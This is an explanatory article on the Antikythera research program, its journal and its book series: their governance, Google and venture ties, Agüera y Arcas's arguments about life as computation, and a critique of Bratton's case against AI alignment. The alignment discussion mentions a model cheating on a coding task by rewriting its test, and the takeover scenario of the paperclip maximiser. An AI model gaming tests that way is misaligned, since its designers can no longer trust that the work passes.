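# The Antikythera journal and book series (Berggruen Institute and MIT Press)

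## Who publishes Antikythera and how the journal is made

Antikythera is a research program in the philosophy of technology. The philosopher Benjamin Bratton directs the program, which is based at the Berggruen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation with offices in Los Angeles, Beijing and Venice. The program and MIT Press publish a web journal, *Antikythera: Journal for the Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, launched in May 2025, and a book series, whose first author is the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. Artificial intelligence is a main subject of both, and their writers tend to treat it as a late stage in the evolution of life on Earth, a view at odds with much current writing on AI risk.

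### The program and its backers

Antikythera gives 2022 as its founding year. The institute announced the program in its magazine, Noema, where the deputy editor, Nils Gilman, interviewed Bratton. Antikythera became a separate research area alongside Berggruen's existing ones on the future of capitalism, the future of democracy, planetary governance and changing ideas of the human. Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, had earlier run two design research programs at the Strelka Institute in Moscow with Nicolay Boyadjiev, now the journal's design editor. He took the idea of the studio, in which people from different fields spend weeks or months on speculative projects, from architecture schools. The institute planned the first Antikythera studio for February to June 2023 in Los Angeles, Mexico City and Seoul, with full funding for participants.

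The institute launched the program in partnership with a foundation called One Project. An early profile by Antikythera describes the institute as the founding partner, which "supports all aspects" of the work, and One Project as a partner in the studio. The journal's website lists the Berggruen Institute as its only supporter, while a masthead from July 2026 instead lists only Nicolas Berggruen, the investor who founded the institute. Neither lists an amount.

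The name comes from a geared astronomical device that divers recovered in 1901 from a shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera. The program dates the device to about 200 BC. Its users could track and predict the movements of the heavens, and Bratton considers it the first computer. It interests him because people used it not only to do arithmetic but also to learn about the sky and their own place under it. In the *Noema* interview, he contrasted this with a habit he sees in continental philosophy, particularly in Jacques Derrida, of dismissing "mere calculation" as a lower form of thought.

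### Three terms

The program uses "planetary computation" to mean all the artificial sensing, networking and computing systems spread over the Earth, studied as a single object. These systems include satellites, undersea cables, data centres, phones and the software that runs on them. Bratton credits the term to his book *The Stack* (2015), where he called these systems an "accidental megastructure" because nobody designed them as a whole.

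*Everything's Computer!*, the Antikythera program's founding essay, also uses the term for what people have learned about the planet through this apparatus. Its main example is climate change. Satellites and instruments on land and at sea collect measurements, and supercomputers fit them into models of the Earth's past and future. The models produce a rate of warming that no one could have observed directly. The argument works best for the pace and pattern of the change, because the basic idea is older than computers. Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand in 1896 how far carbon dioxide might warm the Earth.

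Planetary sapience is the idea that a planet can come to know and steer itself through the intelligence and technology that evolved on it. In a symposium announcement, Antikythera (2024) described a long evolutionary process in which the Earth "folds itself into myriad intelligent forms", living and now also mineral, and through them learns facts such as its own age. Bratton means many kinds of intelligence at different scales, some ancient and some new, rather than a single planetary mind. Together they monitor and model the planet, and he hopes they may one day correct its course. He finds it paradoxical that complex intelligence, which is rare and fragile, is now endangered partly by its own effects on the climate.

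AI alignment ordinarily means making AI systems do what people intend and act in keeping with human values. Writers around Antikythera use the term more loosely, often to describe people adapting to AI. The brief for a studio in London, Antikythera's *Cognitive Infrastructures* (2024), includes the question of how human societies will "align toward the insights and affordances" of AI. Elsewhere the program uses the term "bidirectional alignment", in which people and machines adapt to each other.

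### From a preview at MIT to the first volume

The journal grew out of these studios and the program's lectures. Agüera y Arcas, the physicist Sara Imari Walker, the historian Thomas Moynihan and the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan lectured at the London studio and later wrote for the first volume.

The journal's public history begins at the MIT Media Lab in October 2024. Bratton gave a keynote lecture there on the 23rd, and a day-long symposium on planetary sapience followed on the 25th, with speakers from astrophysics, literature, architecture and AI. MIT's architecture department was one of the hosts. The journal was previewed at the symposium, according to *Antikythera Journal*, a page by Channel Studio, the design firm that built the site with the program.

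The launch took place in Venice on 9 and 10 May 2025, during the opening of *The Next Earth*, an exhibition that Antikythera and MIT's architects put on for the Architecture Biennale. The first release had 17 articles by 12 pairs of authors and designers, according to Antikythera (2025). Three chapters of Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?* went online at the same time. More were due over the summer, before the printed book in September. His shorter *What Is Life?* also came out in 2025.

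Antikythera (2025) announced the "complete" first volume with a second release in November 2025. The release added a collection of short fictions about geopolitics and an article by the historian of science Peter Galison on a planned space telescope. The announcement's author list also includes Nina Beguš, Gašper Beguš and the design group Metahaven, although their joint article is dated 4 February 2026.

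### How an article is made

The editors pair a writer with a designer or design studio, and the two develop the article together. Each article resembles a small website with its own interface, and may combine text with images, animation, sound and working code. A common frame, which the editors call the "Antikythera layer", links the articles. Each article also has a DOI, a permanent identifier that keeps it citable even if its web address changes.

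Amy Brand, the director of MIT Press, has called the journal "a new gold standard for academic publishing", but she is one of its publishers, so her praise counts for little as an outside judgement. The format is clearly useful when an article is about a simulation or a neural network, because readers can watch it run. It also makes each article more expensive to produce, and it is unclear whether peer reviewers should assess only the argument or also the animation and code.

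A glossary on the journal's site gives the articles a shared vocabulary, but it also introduces readers to many of the journal's conclusions. The entry on "artificialization", Bratton's term for the deliberate remaking of things that once evolved blindly, ends with the claim that AI is "not a tool subordinate to human intention" but an evolutionary event on the scale of the planet. Many researchers would contest that. Another entry explains assembly theory, which measures a molecule's complexity by the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it and treats high counts in many copies as a sign of life. Walker, a member of the editorial board, developed the theory with the chemist Lee Cronin. The theory has published critics, but the entry includes only the case in its favour.

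### Peer review and the open calls

Antikythera describes the journal as peer-reviewed, but the description does not specify who chooses the reviewers, how many read each piece or whether they know the author's name. Outsiders therefore have little to check the publishers' claim against.

Before the launch, Antikythera stated that contributions were "invite only", and this seems to have held for full articles until the summer of 2026. Short fiction was an exception. From January to March 2025, Antikythera's *Hemispherical Stacks Call for Submissions* (2025) asked for scenarios of 500 to 750 words about rival blocs of computing infrastructure. The editors promised to review submissions every quarter and to pay $150 for each one they accepted. The collection came out that November with eighteen contributors, including its three editors (Bratton, Chen and the philosopher Lukáš Likavčan) and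 Gilman of *Noema*.

The first open call for essays and technical papers began on 25 June 2026. It is for a special issue on a future society of people and AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions to carry out tasks, often over many steps and with tools. Antikythera's *Agentworld* asks for a proposal of up to 500 words, an optional full draft, and the author's affiliation, CV and a sample of earlier work. Authors who suggest interactive or visual parts should say whether they can produce them themselves. The editors therefore know who the authors are when they make their first selection, which they may base on the proposal alone. Many special issues work this way, but it gives reputation more weight than reviewing anonymous manuscripts does.

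The call also requires every author to explain what the paper adds to the issue's core questions, which Bratton had already set out in a sixty-page brief. Authors can disagree, but within the terms Bratton chose.

### Editors, board and outside interests

Bratton is editor-in-chief, Stephanie Sherman associate editor, Boyadjiev design editor and Dasha Silkina managing editor. The MIT Press staff involved are Brand, Nick Lindsay (director of journals and open access) and Noah Springer (acquisitions editor).

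In November 2025 the editorial board had six members: Agüera y Arcas, Walker, Chen, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, the architect Nicholas de Monchaux and Holly Jean Buck. All but Buck also wrote for that year's volume, as did Bratton and Sherman. By July 2026, the masthead in Bratton's *Agentworld* included a seventh member, Marek Poliks. "The Superdark Factory", a paper on companies that run without people that the journal published on 8 September, lists Poliks and thejaymo among its co-authors. Six of the seven board members have now written for the journal.

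The first volume is largely the work of one circle, which fits the journal's stated purpose of developing a "school of thought". Publication under the MIT Press name is weak evidence that sceptics outside the circle tested the arguments first. The overlap between board and contributors doesn't prove that any paper escaped scrutiny, since young journals often begin with their founders' work and a board member may have had no part in reviewing their own article or a friend's. A published rule keeping board members out of decisions on their own papers would address part of this concern.

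The journal's circle has close ties to Google. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all list the company's Paradigms of Intelligence team as an affiliation in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026). Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, founded that team, according to the author note to *AI Is Evolving*, which he wrote with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. Bratton has been a visiting researcher there since 2024, the year before the journal opened. He describes the team's work as running from chip design to models of "societies of billions of virtual agents", which is close to the subject of his special issue. Antikythera also lists staff of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, among the researchers at the London studio. According to Antikythera, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas published an essay on AI agents with Manyika at the DeepMind Institute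 in September 2026.

Both men state these affiliations openly. The journal's chief editor and the first author of its book series both hold posts at a company with a large commercial stake in how governments and the public respond to AI, a subject both write about. The journal's masthead lists no funding from Google, and the affiliations do not show that the company has any say over what the journal publishes.

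The program has also added an investment side. *Diffusion*, a founding statement by Antikythera, presents a venture arm meant to channel "capital, ideas and talent" towards projects that fit the program's view of the future. It describes the journal and the book series as part of this effort, two of the places where the program refines an investment thesis before others build on it. The statement names no company that the venture arm has backed, and in it Antikythera promises to supply the ideas behind companies rather than the companies themselves. *Diffusion* also favours spreading capable AI quickly and cheaply, and prefers experiment from below to "top-down mandates".

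Of all these connections, Diffusion bears most directly on the journal's independence because it belongs to the program itself. A Google post is a personal affiliation, which readers can take into account author by author. Through Diffusion, Antikythera hopes to help finance the rapid spread of AI, a policy that some of its authors defend in the journal, and it will have a material interest in that policy if the venture succeeds. Their arguments can still be sound. Nothing on record suggests that an investor has shaped an article, and Bratton held many of these views well before the fund existed.

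## The books What Is Life? and What Is Intelligence?

The MIT Press series so far consists of two books by Agüera y Arcas, both published in 2025. The Berggruen Institute announced the shorter one, *What Is Life?*, as the first title in the series and the first part of the longer *What Is Intelligence?*. It said it would share news of further titles but did not name any. Berggruen Press published *Accept All Cookies*, a collection of key concepts, separately from the series.

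*What Is Life?* takes its title from a 1944 book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who asked how living things stay orderly when matter left to itself tends towards disorder. *What Is Intelligence?*, the longer book, is 600 pages and extends the argument from the first cells through brains and societies to AI. Antikythera hosts the text free online. In the *Foreword*, Bratton calls the author "my dear friend" and suggests that life, intelligence and technology may be three names for one process in which computation is central.

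The Financial Times named *What Is Intelligence?* one of its best technology books of 2025, according to Penguin Random House, which sells it. The Los Angeles Review of Books ran a long, friendly interview with Agüera y Arcas. Neither is a strong test of the book's argument. A July 2026 paper that he co-wrote with his team at Google is a more demanding test, and it undercuts one of the book's main claims.

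### Life as computation

The argument begins with the question of how a machine could copy itself. A crystal grows by acting as a template for more crystal, but a machine with internal parts can't serve as its own template, and it seems odd that any machine could build another as complicated as itself. In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann described one that could. Agüera y Arcas explains the design in *Origins*, the first chapter in Antikythera's online edition. A tape holds building instructions. Machine A reads the tape and builds what it describes, while machine B copies the tape without interpreting it. If the tape describes A and B, the two machines together can build a second A and B and give them a copy of the tape. Changes to the tape pass to the next generation, so the design can evolve.

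Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and cells turned out to match it. DNA is the tape. Ribosomes, which build proteins, do the work of machine A, and the enzyme that copies DNA does the work of machine B. Following the instructions takes repetition and branching (add this amino acid if the next three letters are CGA, stop if they are UAG), as running a computer program does. Agüera y Arcas therefore considers DNA to be literally a program. Interviewed in *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?* (Crockett, 2025), he defined life as matter that computes, modifies itself, grows, heals and makes copies that inherit its traits. Under this definition, what life does matters more than what it is made of, just as insects and birds both fly although their wings are made of different materials.

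The argument from copying to computing is weaker than it looks. In *Survival*, the second chapter, Agüera y Arcas holds that open-ended evolution needs a constructor that is also a full Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. But a ribosome works through a fixed table of codes, which requires much less than a Turing machine. Simple copying requires even less. In one of the programming languages his team tried, a program one byte long can copy itself. Von Neumann's design explains how a copier can also carry instructions for other things, and so how evolution can keep going, but it doesn't establish that everything a living body does is computation.

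### The soup of random programs

If life is a kind of computation, then a world that can compute might produce something lifelike without help. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested this by checking whether self-copying programs would arise from random programs acting on one another. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) gives two earlier examples of self-copying programs. Thomas Ray put a copier of his own design into his virtual world, Tierra, and watched it evolve, while John Koza found that random search could turn up self-copying programs in Lisp.

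BFF is an adaptation of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight commands. In BFF, a program and its data share one tape, and the commands Brainfuck uses for input and output instead copy a byte from one place on the tape to another. Programs can therefore rewrite themselves and each other. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the computer skips nearly all the rest.

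A standard run starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the computer joins random pairs of programs into 128-byte tapes. It runs each tape until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters, then cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup. The researchers set no goal and gave no reward for copying.

Very little happens at first. Then, in some runs, a program appears that copies itself over whatever partner it meets, and its descendants soon fill the soup. To detect these takeovers, the team calculated the entropy of the soup's individual bytes, which measures how evenly the byte values are spread, and subtracted the soup's compressed size per byte. The difference is close to zero for random noise and rises when the same strings recur. In one run, the researchers also tagged every byte and traced the first copier to a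 single tape around epoch 2,355, though a later family of copiers took over the soup.

Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, at a mutation rate of 0.024%. Takeovers were about as common without mutation, and rose to roughly half of runs when the pattern of pairings was also fixed. To check whether the random starting programs had already included a copier, the team stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found only three takeovers. A copier present from the start would have done much better, since one that the researchers wrote and planted took over in 22% of runs in the same span. The team concluded that copiers arise mostly from programs modifying themselves and each other.

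The result held in some other languages. In a version of Forth, almost every run produced a takeover within 1,000 epochs, and copiers also arose on a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s. They didn't arise in SUBLEQ, a language that can compute anything with a single instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the team could write took 60 bytes. The team then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but still no copiers arose, although planted ones spread easily.

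The SUBLEQ result fits poorly with Agüera y Arcas's claim in the book that life arises "whenever conditions permit". The conditions he lists are an environment that supports computation, some randomness and enough time. SUBLEQ had the first two, but no copier arose. It may have needed far more time, but a more likely explanation is that a copier can arise by chance only if a short one exists. Whether one exists depends on the particular language or chemistry, and the general theory of computation doesn't guarantee it.

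### Mergers or mutation

The book also draws a lesson from the soup about symbiogenesis, or evolution by merger, in which separate living things join into a larger unit that reproduces as one. The biologist Lynn Margulis made the classic case for it in the 1960s with mitochondria, which power our cells and descend from bacteria that another single-celled organism engulfed about two billion years ago. Agüera y Arcas thinks such mergers explain why life grows more complex. Mutation can adjust the shape of a finch's beak, but a merger creates a new kind of thing with new parts to vary, much as a stone point, a shaft and sinew make a spear.

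He sees the same process in the soup, where scraps of code that copy a few bytes collide and combine until one combination copies the whole tape. Because this happens even without mutation, he writes that BFF suggests symbiogenesis is a more important source of evolutionary novelty than random mutation.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which Agüera y Arcas co-authored, tests that idea. The 2024 team could recognise copiers only after they had taken over the soup. The new team built a detector that runs a program against random partners for five generations, in several parallel trials, and counts it as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive. This let them compare the soup with methods in which programs never interact.

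| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, bytes as frequent as those the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

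The soup does about six times better than blind chance at finding copiers, but worse than random draws that favour instructions. Some of the advantage of those draws comes from the researchers' own knowledge. For example, they added the value 64 because it helps a program start copying at the right distance. But choosing each byte by a coin flip between instructions and other bytes takes little design, and it still found copiers about ten times faster than the soup. The choice of bytes matters just as much for gradual mutation. When the team changed one byte in 200 at each step, the best mix found a copier after 1.9 million programs on average, while the uniform mix needed 950 million.

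The team also blocked mergers directly by cancelling any interaction that built a string from too many earlier mergers. Copiers still appeared, somewhat later under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over the soup.

The 2024 controls show that copiers can arise without mutation, but the 2026 results show that they can also arise without interaction, and sooner if the mutations favour the right bytes. The soup is therefore no longer evidence for ranking merger above mutation as the source of the first copier, although a copier still needs interaction to spread. Knierim and colleagues still expect recombination to be powerful in biology, but they don't consider BFF a good model of it.

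The biological case for mergers doesn't depend on the soup. At least 8% of the human genome consists of remnants of retroviruses, which insert their genes into their hosts' DNA, and some of those remnants now help form the placenta. Nearly half of the genome consists of stretches that can move or copy themselves, or once could. This is good evidence that mergers matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that they matter more than mutation, because merged genomes keep changing. Mitochondria, for instance, lost most of their original genes after their ancestors began living inside other cells.

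As a model of life's origin, the soup starts with advantages that the early Earth lacked. It has a ready-made instruction for copying a byte and a computer that runs every program without wearing out, and it needs no energy source, as the book acknowledges. On the early Earth, copying had to arise from chemistry alone. The experiment makes it more believable that self-copying can begin without a designer, but it can't show how likely that is on a given planet or whether genes or metabolism came first.

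### Prediction, and AI as a merger

Agüera y Arcas connects life to intelligence through prediction. A living thing lasts longer if it can predict its surroundings, other creatures and its own future states, and he takes intelligence to be this ability. He therefore concludes that anything alive must have some intelligence.

His confidence about AI comes partly from unexpected results at Google, where his team built software that suggests the next word on phone keyboards. He told Crockett that he hadn't expected larger versions to solve word problems or follow the feelings of characters in a story. When they did, he took it as support for an older idea in neuroscience, that brains evolved to predict. He also thinks a system must understand in order to predict well. A child can memorise the one-digit times table, but nobody can memorise every product of three-digit numbers, so a system that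 gets those right must have learned a method.

The times-table example counters the complaint that language models are "just statistics", because a compact enough summary of the statistics can contain a method. The evidence about brains is weaker. If a machine becomes capable by learning to predict, prediction is one way to gain those capabilities, but brains may have gained them another way. Agüera y Arcas also recalls a public debate with the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who said that language models lack common sense. He gave her three or four of the puzzles that sceptics use to show this, and she got one wrong. The story is a good reason not to judge a mind by single mistakes, but people and models may still fail for different reasons.

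In the last chapter, *Evolutionary Transition*, Agüera y Arcas places AI in the history of mergers. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed a few major evolutionary transitions, such as the origin of complex cells and of human language. In such a transition, units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as a whole. They divide up the work, and a new way of storing and passing on information appears. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution to the list, and then AI, which he describes as a partnership between people and machines. In Antikythera's statement of the series' aims, Bratton goes further and writes that humans are "not the protagonist" of this larger process but "the vehicle".

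AI fits two of the three criteria fairly well, since people and models increasingly divide up work, and trained networks store information in a new form. The criterion about reproduction is the problem, because people can still have children without AI, and AI models never reproduced on their own. Agüera y Arcas argues instead that people now depend on machines. He writes that a weapon that destroyed electronics across the United States would have been no catastrophe in 1924 but would now cause mass death. That makes machines vital to the survival of modern populations, but it falls short of people and machines reproducing as one unit. He seems aware of this, since a footnote predicts that AI will "soon meet that bar", although the main text presents it as a transition already under way.

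### AI risk and "Beyond Alignment"

In the same chapter, Agüera y Arcas argues against treating AI as humanity's greatest danger. He ranks hostile superintelligence above an asteroid strike but "nowhere near" nuclear war and climate change. He worries more about disinformation, surveillance and the economy. He retells a thought experiment by the futurist Martin Ford, in which tireless aliens arrive and offer to work for nothing. Businesses thrive until nobody has wages to spend, and then the economy collapses. AI that did exactly what people asked could have the same effect, so he takes guaranteed income seriously.

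Agüera y Arcas is less worried about a takeover because he thinks the fear rests on a mistaken theory of intelligence. The best-known illustration of the fear is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up converting the Earth, including its people, into paperclips. The story assumes that a very intelligent system will maximise a single quantity, but Agüera y Arcas argues that no living thing does this. In experiments from 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people may prefer B to A and C to B, but A to C, which is inconsistent with maximising a single quantity.

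Agüera y Arcas compares a creature's life to an ant walking on a tent. The ground at the edges represents death from hunger, cold or other causes, and the ant may wander anywhere above it. He argues that if the ant always climbed towards higher value, it could never walk in a circle. Real creatures do go in circles, so they can't be maximising any one value.

This argument works for an ant that climbs a fixed slope, but not for a system that adds up rewards over time, because such a system can go in circles forever. For example, a racing program that scores a point for every lap will keep circling the track. Bostrom's AI also accumulates rewards, since it counts paperclips as it makes them.

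A dangerous agent doesn't need a single goal either. Humans are Agüera y Arcas's main example of creatures that maximise nothing, and humans built the nuclear arsenals and warmed the climate, the two dangers he ranks highest. He also blames much of the fear of AI on utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best act produces the most total happiness. But someone can reject utilitarianism and still worry about a capable machine with bad goals. In a footnote, he quotes Bostrom denying that he is any kind of utilitarian.

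In the section "Beyond Alignment", Agüera y Arcas offers his alternative. He writes that intelligence is "an ecology", a process in which many different minds model one another. He argues that if one kind of agent crowded out the rest, the world would be poorer and less intelligent, so people should protect variety and accept that the meaning of "we" will change. This ideal is appealing, and it gives a good reason not to want a universe full of copies of anything. But judging a takeover to be bad doesn't prevent one. Mergers can also be bad for one of the partners. He points out that battery chickens aren't winners just because they are numerous, and that early farming left people less healthy and less free.

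### The dispute over consciousness

The book's boldest claim is that some AI systems already "have a claim to intelligence, consciousness, and free will", as Penguin Random House puts it. Agüera y Arcas explained free will to Crockett with the example of someone choosing a meal for next week's flight, who imagines being on the plane and compares how each option would feel. He considers this a real choice because a model of the self guides it. No such model can be complete, so people remain partly unpredictable even to themselves. On this account, which doesn't require neurons, a machine that modelled itself in this way would also have free will.

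In January 2026 the neuroscientist Anil Seth made the opposite case in *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, an essay in the institute's own magazine, *Noema*. Seth distinguishes intelligence, which concerns what a system can do, from consciousness, which concerns whether it feels like anything to be that system. People tend to confuse the two because they occur together in humans, and fluent language makes the mistake easier. Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. The same computer program can run on different hardware, but a brain's program can't be cleanly separated from its cells, which are continually keeping themselves alive. He suspects that consciousness depends on that living process. He sees no more reason to expect a simulated brain to feel than to expect a simulated storm to make anything wet.

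Seth and Agüera y Arcas both think of the brain as an organ of prediction, and both tie minds closely to life. Agüera y Arcas's best answer to Seth is that if life is itself a form of computation, its link to minds gives no reason to rule out computers. He also responds to the objection that brains look nothing like laptops, arguing that computing can be noisy and spread over billions of parts working at once, and that a computer of one design can in principle imitate any other.

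That answer is only as strong as the claim that life is computation, which the book supports best for copying and inheritance. Metabolism is harder to explain as computation, because a program that models digestion extracts no energy from food, however accurate it is. Timing is also a problem. Agüera y Arcas notes that one computer may imitate another very slowly, and that for most purposes the delay is only a nuisance. Seth objects that the theory of computation covers the order of steps but not how long they take, whereas a living brain has to act in real time to survive.

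The self-modelling that Agüera y Arcas describes could explain why a system talks and plans as if it had an inner life. A machine's behaviour can't settle whether it actually has one, because both men expect a good enough predictor to sound conscious.

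## The journal's first volume and its case against AI alignment

In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, her article for the journal's first volume, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argues that language models are capable of cognition, by which she means interpreting information in a context that gives it meaning. Her reason is that they pass a modified version of the five tests she applies to living things: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. She leaves aside the question of consciousness.

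Hayles designed the tests to separate cognition from reflex. In 1853 Eduard Pflüger removed the brains of several frogs and laid acid-soaked paper on their bellies. The frogs still wiped at the acid with one leg, and when he cut that leg off, they used the other. Hayles classes this as a reflex, with no flexibility, anticipation or learning. But switching legs looks fairly flexible, so the result depends heavily on who applies the tests. She applies them more generously to language models. They can't sense their physical surroundings, so she counts the picture of the world they build from text as a "conceptual environment" that they sense instead. She also cites the variation in their answers to a repeated prompt, but choosing randomly among likely words is enough to produce that, so their ability to adjust to context is better evidence.

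### Life, machines and planets

The physicist Sara Imari Walker argues that life is information that keeps building matter into new forms over very long periods. Antikythera recorded her lecture on the idea, *Recursive Worlds*, in London in July 2024. In her theory, according to the Long Now Foundation (2025), the basic unit of life is the lineage, not the cell. Walker therefore counts as life anything that only evolution and selection could have produced. Hayles draws on this to place AI in life's family tree. The definition is broad enough to include teaspoons, but the laboratory evidence is about molecules. According to the journal's glossary, molecules that need more than about fifteen joining steps have been found only in biological samples. This finding may help in the search for life on other planets, but it has little bearing on software.

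In *Planetary Sapience & Planetary Stupidity*, the historian Thomas Moynihan argues that people and their instruments have given the Earth something like memory and foresight, and that people learned mostly by getting things wrong. One of his examples is the Belgian chemist Corneille-Jean Koene. In 1856, decades ahead of his time, Koene worked out that the early Earth had no free oxygen and that plants had supplied it. He also thought carbon dioxide was running out and that the resulting cold would end human life within ten centuries. His audience applauded when he said cities should burn more coal, because he believed the sulphurous fumes disinfected the air. Koene held patents and belonged to Belgium's industrialist class, and Moynihan considers his lectures motivated reasoning.

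The volume's most concrete article is Galison's *Planetary Vision*. He argues that the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first image of a black hole in 2019, made the Earth part of the instrument rather than just the thing under study. The telescope is a network of radio dishes spread from Hawaii to the South Pole. A single dish records far more noise than signal, so astronomers compare recordings from two dishes at a time and discard whatever reached only one. Each pair picks up a different level of detail, depending on how far apart the dishes would appear as seen from the black hole. That apparent distance changes as the Earth turns, which gradually fills in the picture. Galison is working on a mission to add a dish in orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, which would make the image three times sharper.

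Lukáš Likavčan argues in *Long L* that ecology should give up its Earth-bound assumptions and stop treating the line between biology and technology as fundamental. A five-page paper by Likavčan (2026) applies this to astronomy, arguing that if an ecology is any arrangement in which agents and their surroundings shape each other, scientists should study signs of life and signs of technology on other planets together. Stephanie Sherman writes about automation, which the volume's announcement treats as having a "natural history", much like intelligence.

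The short fictions in *Hemispherical Stacks* are closer to current events. They share the premise that computing is splitting into rival spheres of influence, each with its own hardware, software and ideas of what digital technology is for. Antikythera says that states now claim sovereignty over data, and above all over the right to build models from it.

Two of the contributors, Christina Lu and Dalena Tran, had earlier worked with Connor Cook on *Whole Earth Codec*, a scenario about the opposite outcome, a single system for the whole planet. Sensors around the world feed ecological data into a large general-purpose AI model. Records about individual people make up only a small part of its training data. Owners of private data can contribute through federated learning, which trains a shared model without requiring them to hand over their records. The result is an observatory directed inward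 at the Earth, and its designers imagine it helping ecosystems, including human ones, reorganise themselves. Federated learning might solve the privacy problem, but people would still have to settle who decides what to reorganise.

### "After Alignment"

Bratton presented that scenario in *After Alignment*, a June 2023 lecture that the journal published in 2025. The lecture contains the volume's most direct argument about AI safety.

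Bratton begins by asking how AI can be dangerous both because it reflects people and because it doesn't. In his account, people who work on AI ethics complain that AI absorbs the prejudices and inequalities of the society that built it, while people who work on alignment complain that a powerful system might pursue ends that have nothing to do with human values.

Bratton thinks both groups share an assumption he calls reflectionism, which holds that AI is, or ought to be, a mirror of human beings and their culture. The ethicists believe it already is one, and the alignment camp wants to make it one. He traces this assumption to the Turing test. Alan Turing suggested that if a machine could pass for a person in conversation, that would be enough to call it intelligent. Later readers turned this into a requirement that a machine must think the way people believe they think to count as intelligent.

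Bratton agrees that AI resembles people, but he thinks the important resemblance is to their brains, not to their picture of themselves. Language models and neurons both work by repeated prediction. He also mentions research on how image models detect edges, which pointed scientists to a similar, previously unidentified mechanism in the human brain. He compares AI to a laboratory rat, on which researchers can test ideas about people.

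In the lecture, Bratton borrows the writer Stanisław Lem's distinction between technologies that mainly change the world and those that mainly reveal it, such as the telescope, and argues that AI does both. Antikythera's researchers use the term "epistemic overhang" for the possibility that AI will discover things that human science struggles to absorb. For Bratton, unfamiliar ideas from a machine are "the deeper point of AI", while alignment researchers might see such a machine as a problem to fix.

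He concludes that "lower case alignment" is a useful design tactic for making a machine do what its makers intend, but that alignment with a capital A, which makes present human values the permanent guide for machine intelligence, is inadequate as a long-term philosophy. He proposes instead a two-way alignment, in which AI adapts to "culture's wisdom" and culture adapts to "AI's disclosures".

### What is left against technical alignment

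Bratton admits that his description fits the "popular and populist guise" of alignment better than the serious research, and he calls the opposition between the two camps a "cartoon binary". Without that simplification, the contradiction mostly disappears, because someone can consistently worry about both problems. A language model can learn the stereotype that nurses are women from its training text, and the same model can cheat on a programming task by rewriting the test, against its designers' intentions.

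Technical alignment doesn't depend on reflectionism either. In a widely used definition from 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. A guide dog can do that without resembling its owner. The classic arguments about AI risk begin by warning against expecting machines to think like people, and Bostrom's paperclip maker is frightening because it is so unlike us.

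Bratton's point about time is stronger. People's values change, sometimes because they discover something, and an AI built to uphold the values of 1850 would have preserved much that people now find appalling. Any plan to give a powerful system a fixed list of values has this problem. Many alignment researchers share this worry and prefer systems that people can correct. A machine that keeps doing what people want after they change their minds doesn't prevent their values from changing. So the objection applies to some versions of alignment but not to the goal itself.

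He also complains of "alignment overfitting". Developers had trained chatbots to avoid sex and violence so thoroughly that the models couldn't discuss either meaningfully, although both played a large part in the evolution of animal minds. It was a fair criticism of some products in 2023. But he credits alignment researchers with the method behind such training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the raters reward too much caution, developers can use the same method to reduce it.

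### Which changes should people accept?

Two-way alignment needs a way to tell good adaptation from bad. Bratton wants society to evolve "in a positive sense" in response to AI, but he doesn't explain what would make a change positive. His usual example, climate science, makes this look easier than it is. Scientists can check the measured rate of warming, and people should believe it, but they also need values to decide how much to give up for their great-grandchildren. Yet in his lecture, Bratton treats "strong alignment with human values" with suspicion.

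Moynihan's story about Koene illustrates the gap. Koene's listeners were adapting to new knowledge about the atmosphere, some of it correct, and they applauded a plan to fill the air with sulphur. Galison's astronomers have a better rule, since they keep a signal only when separate telescopes detect it. That kind of check would be hardest to carry out when a machine has found something people can't yet follow, which is where Bratton most wants them to adapt.

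Computer scientists also write about alignment in both directions. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen et al., 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and sorts them into work on aligning AI with humans and work on aligning humans with AI. The second group includes research on helping people to understand AI systems, judge their output critically and work with them as they change. Shen and colleagues want people to adapt so that they can use AI well and stay in charge of it, and experimenters can measure whether that happens. Bratton wants people to reconsider what they are, which is a bigger and perhaps more interesting question, but he gives no way to tell whether an answer to it is an improvement.

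Later experiments show that people can adapt to AI in the wrong direction. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. The answers were slightly biased towards sad, and an algorithm trained on them was more biased. New participants who worked with the algorithm then aligned with it and became more biased themselves.

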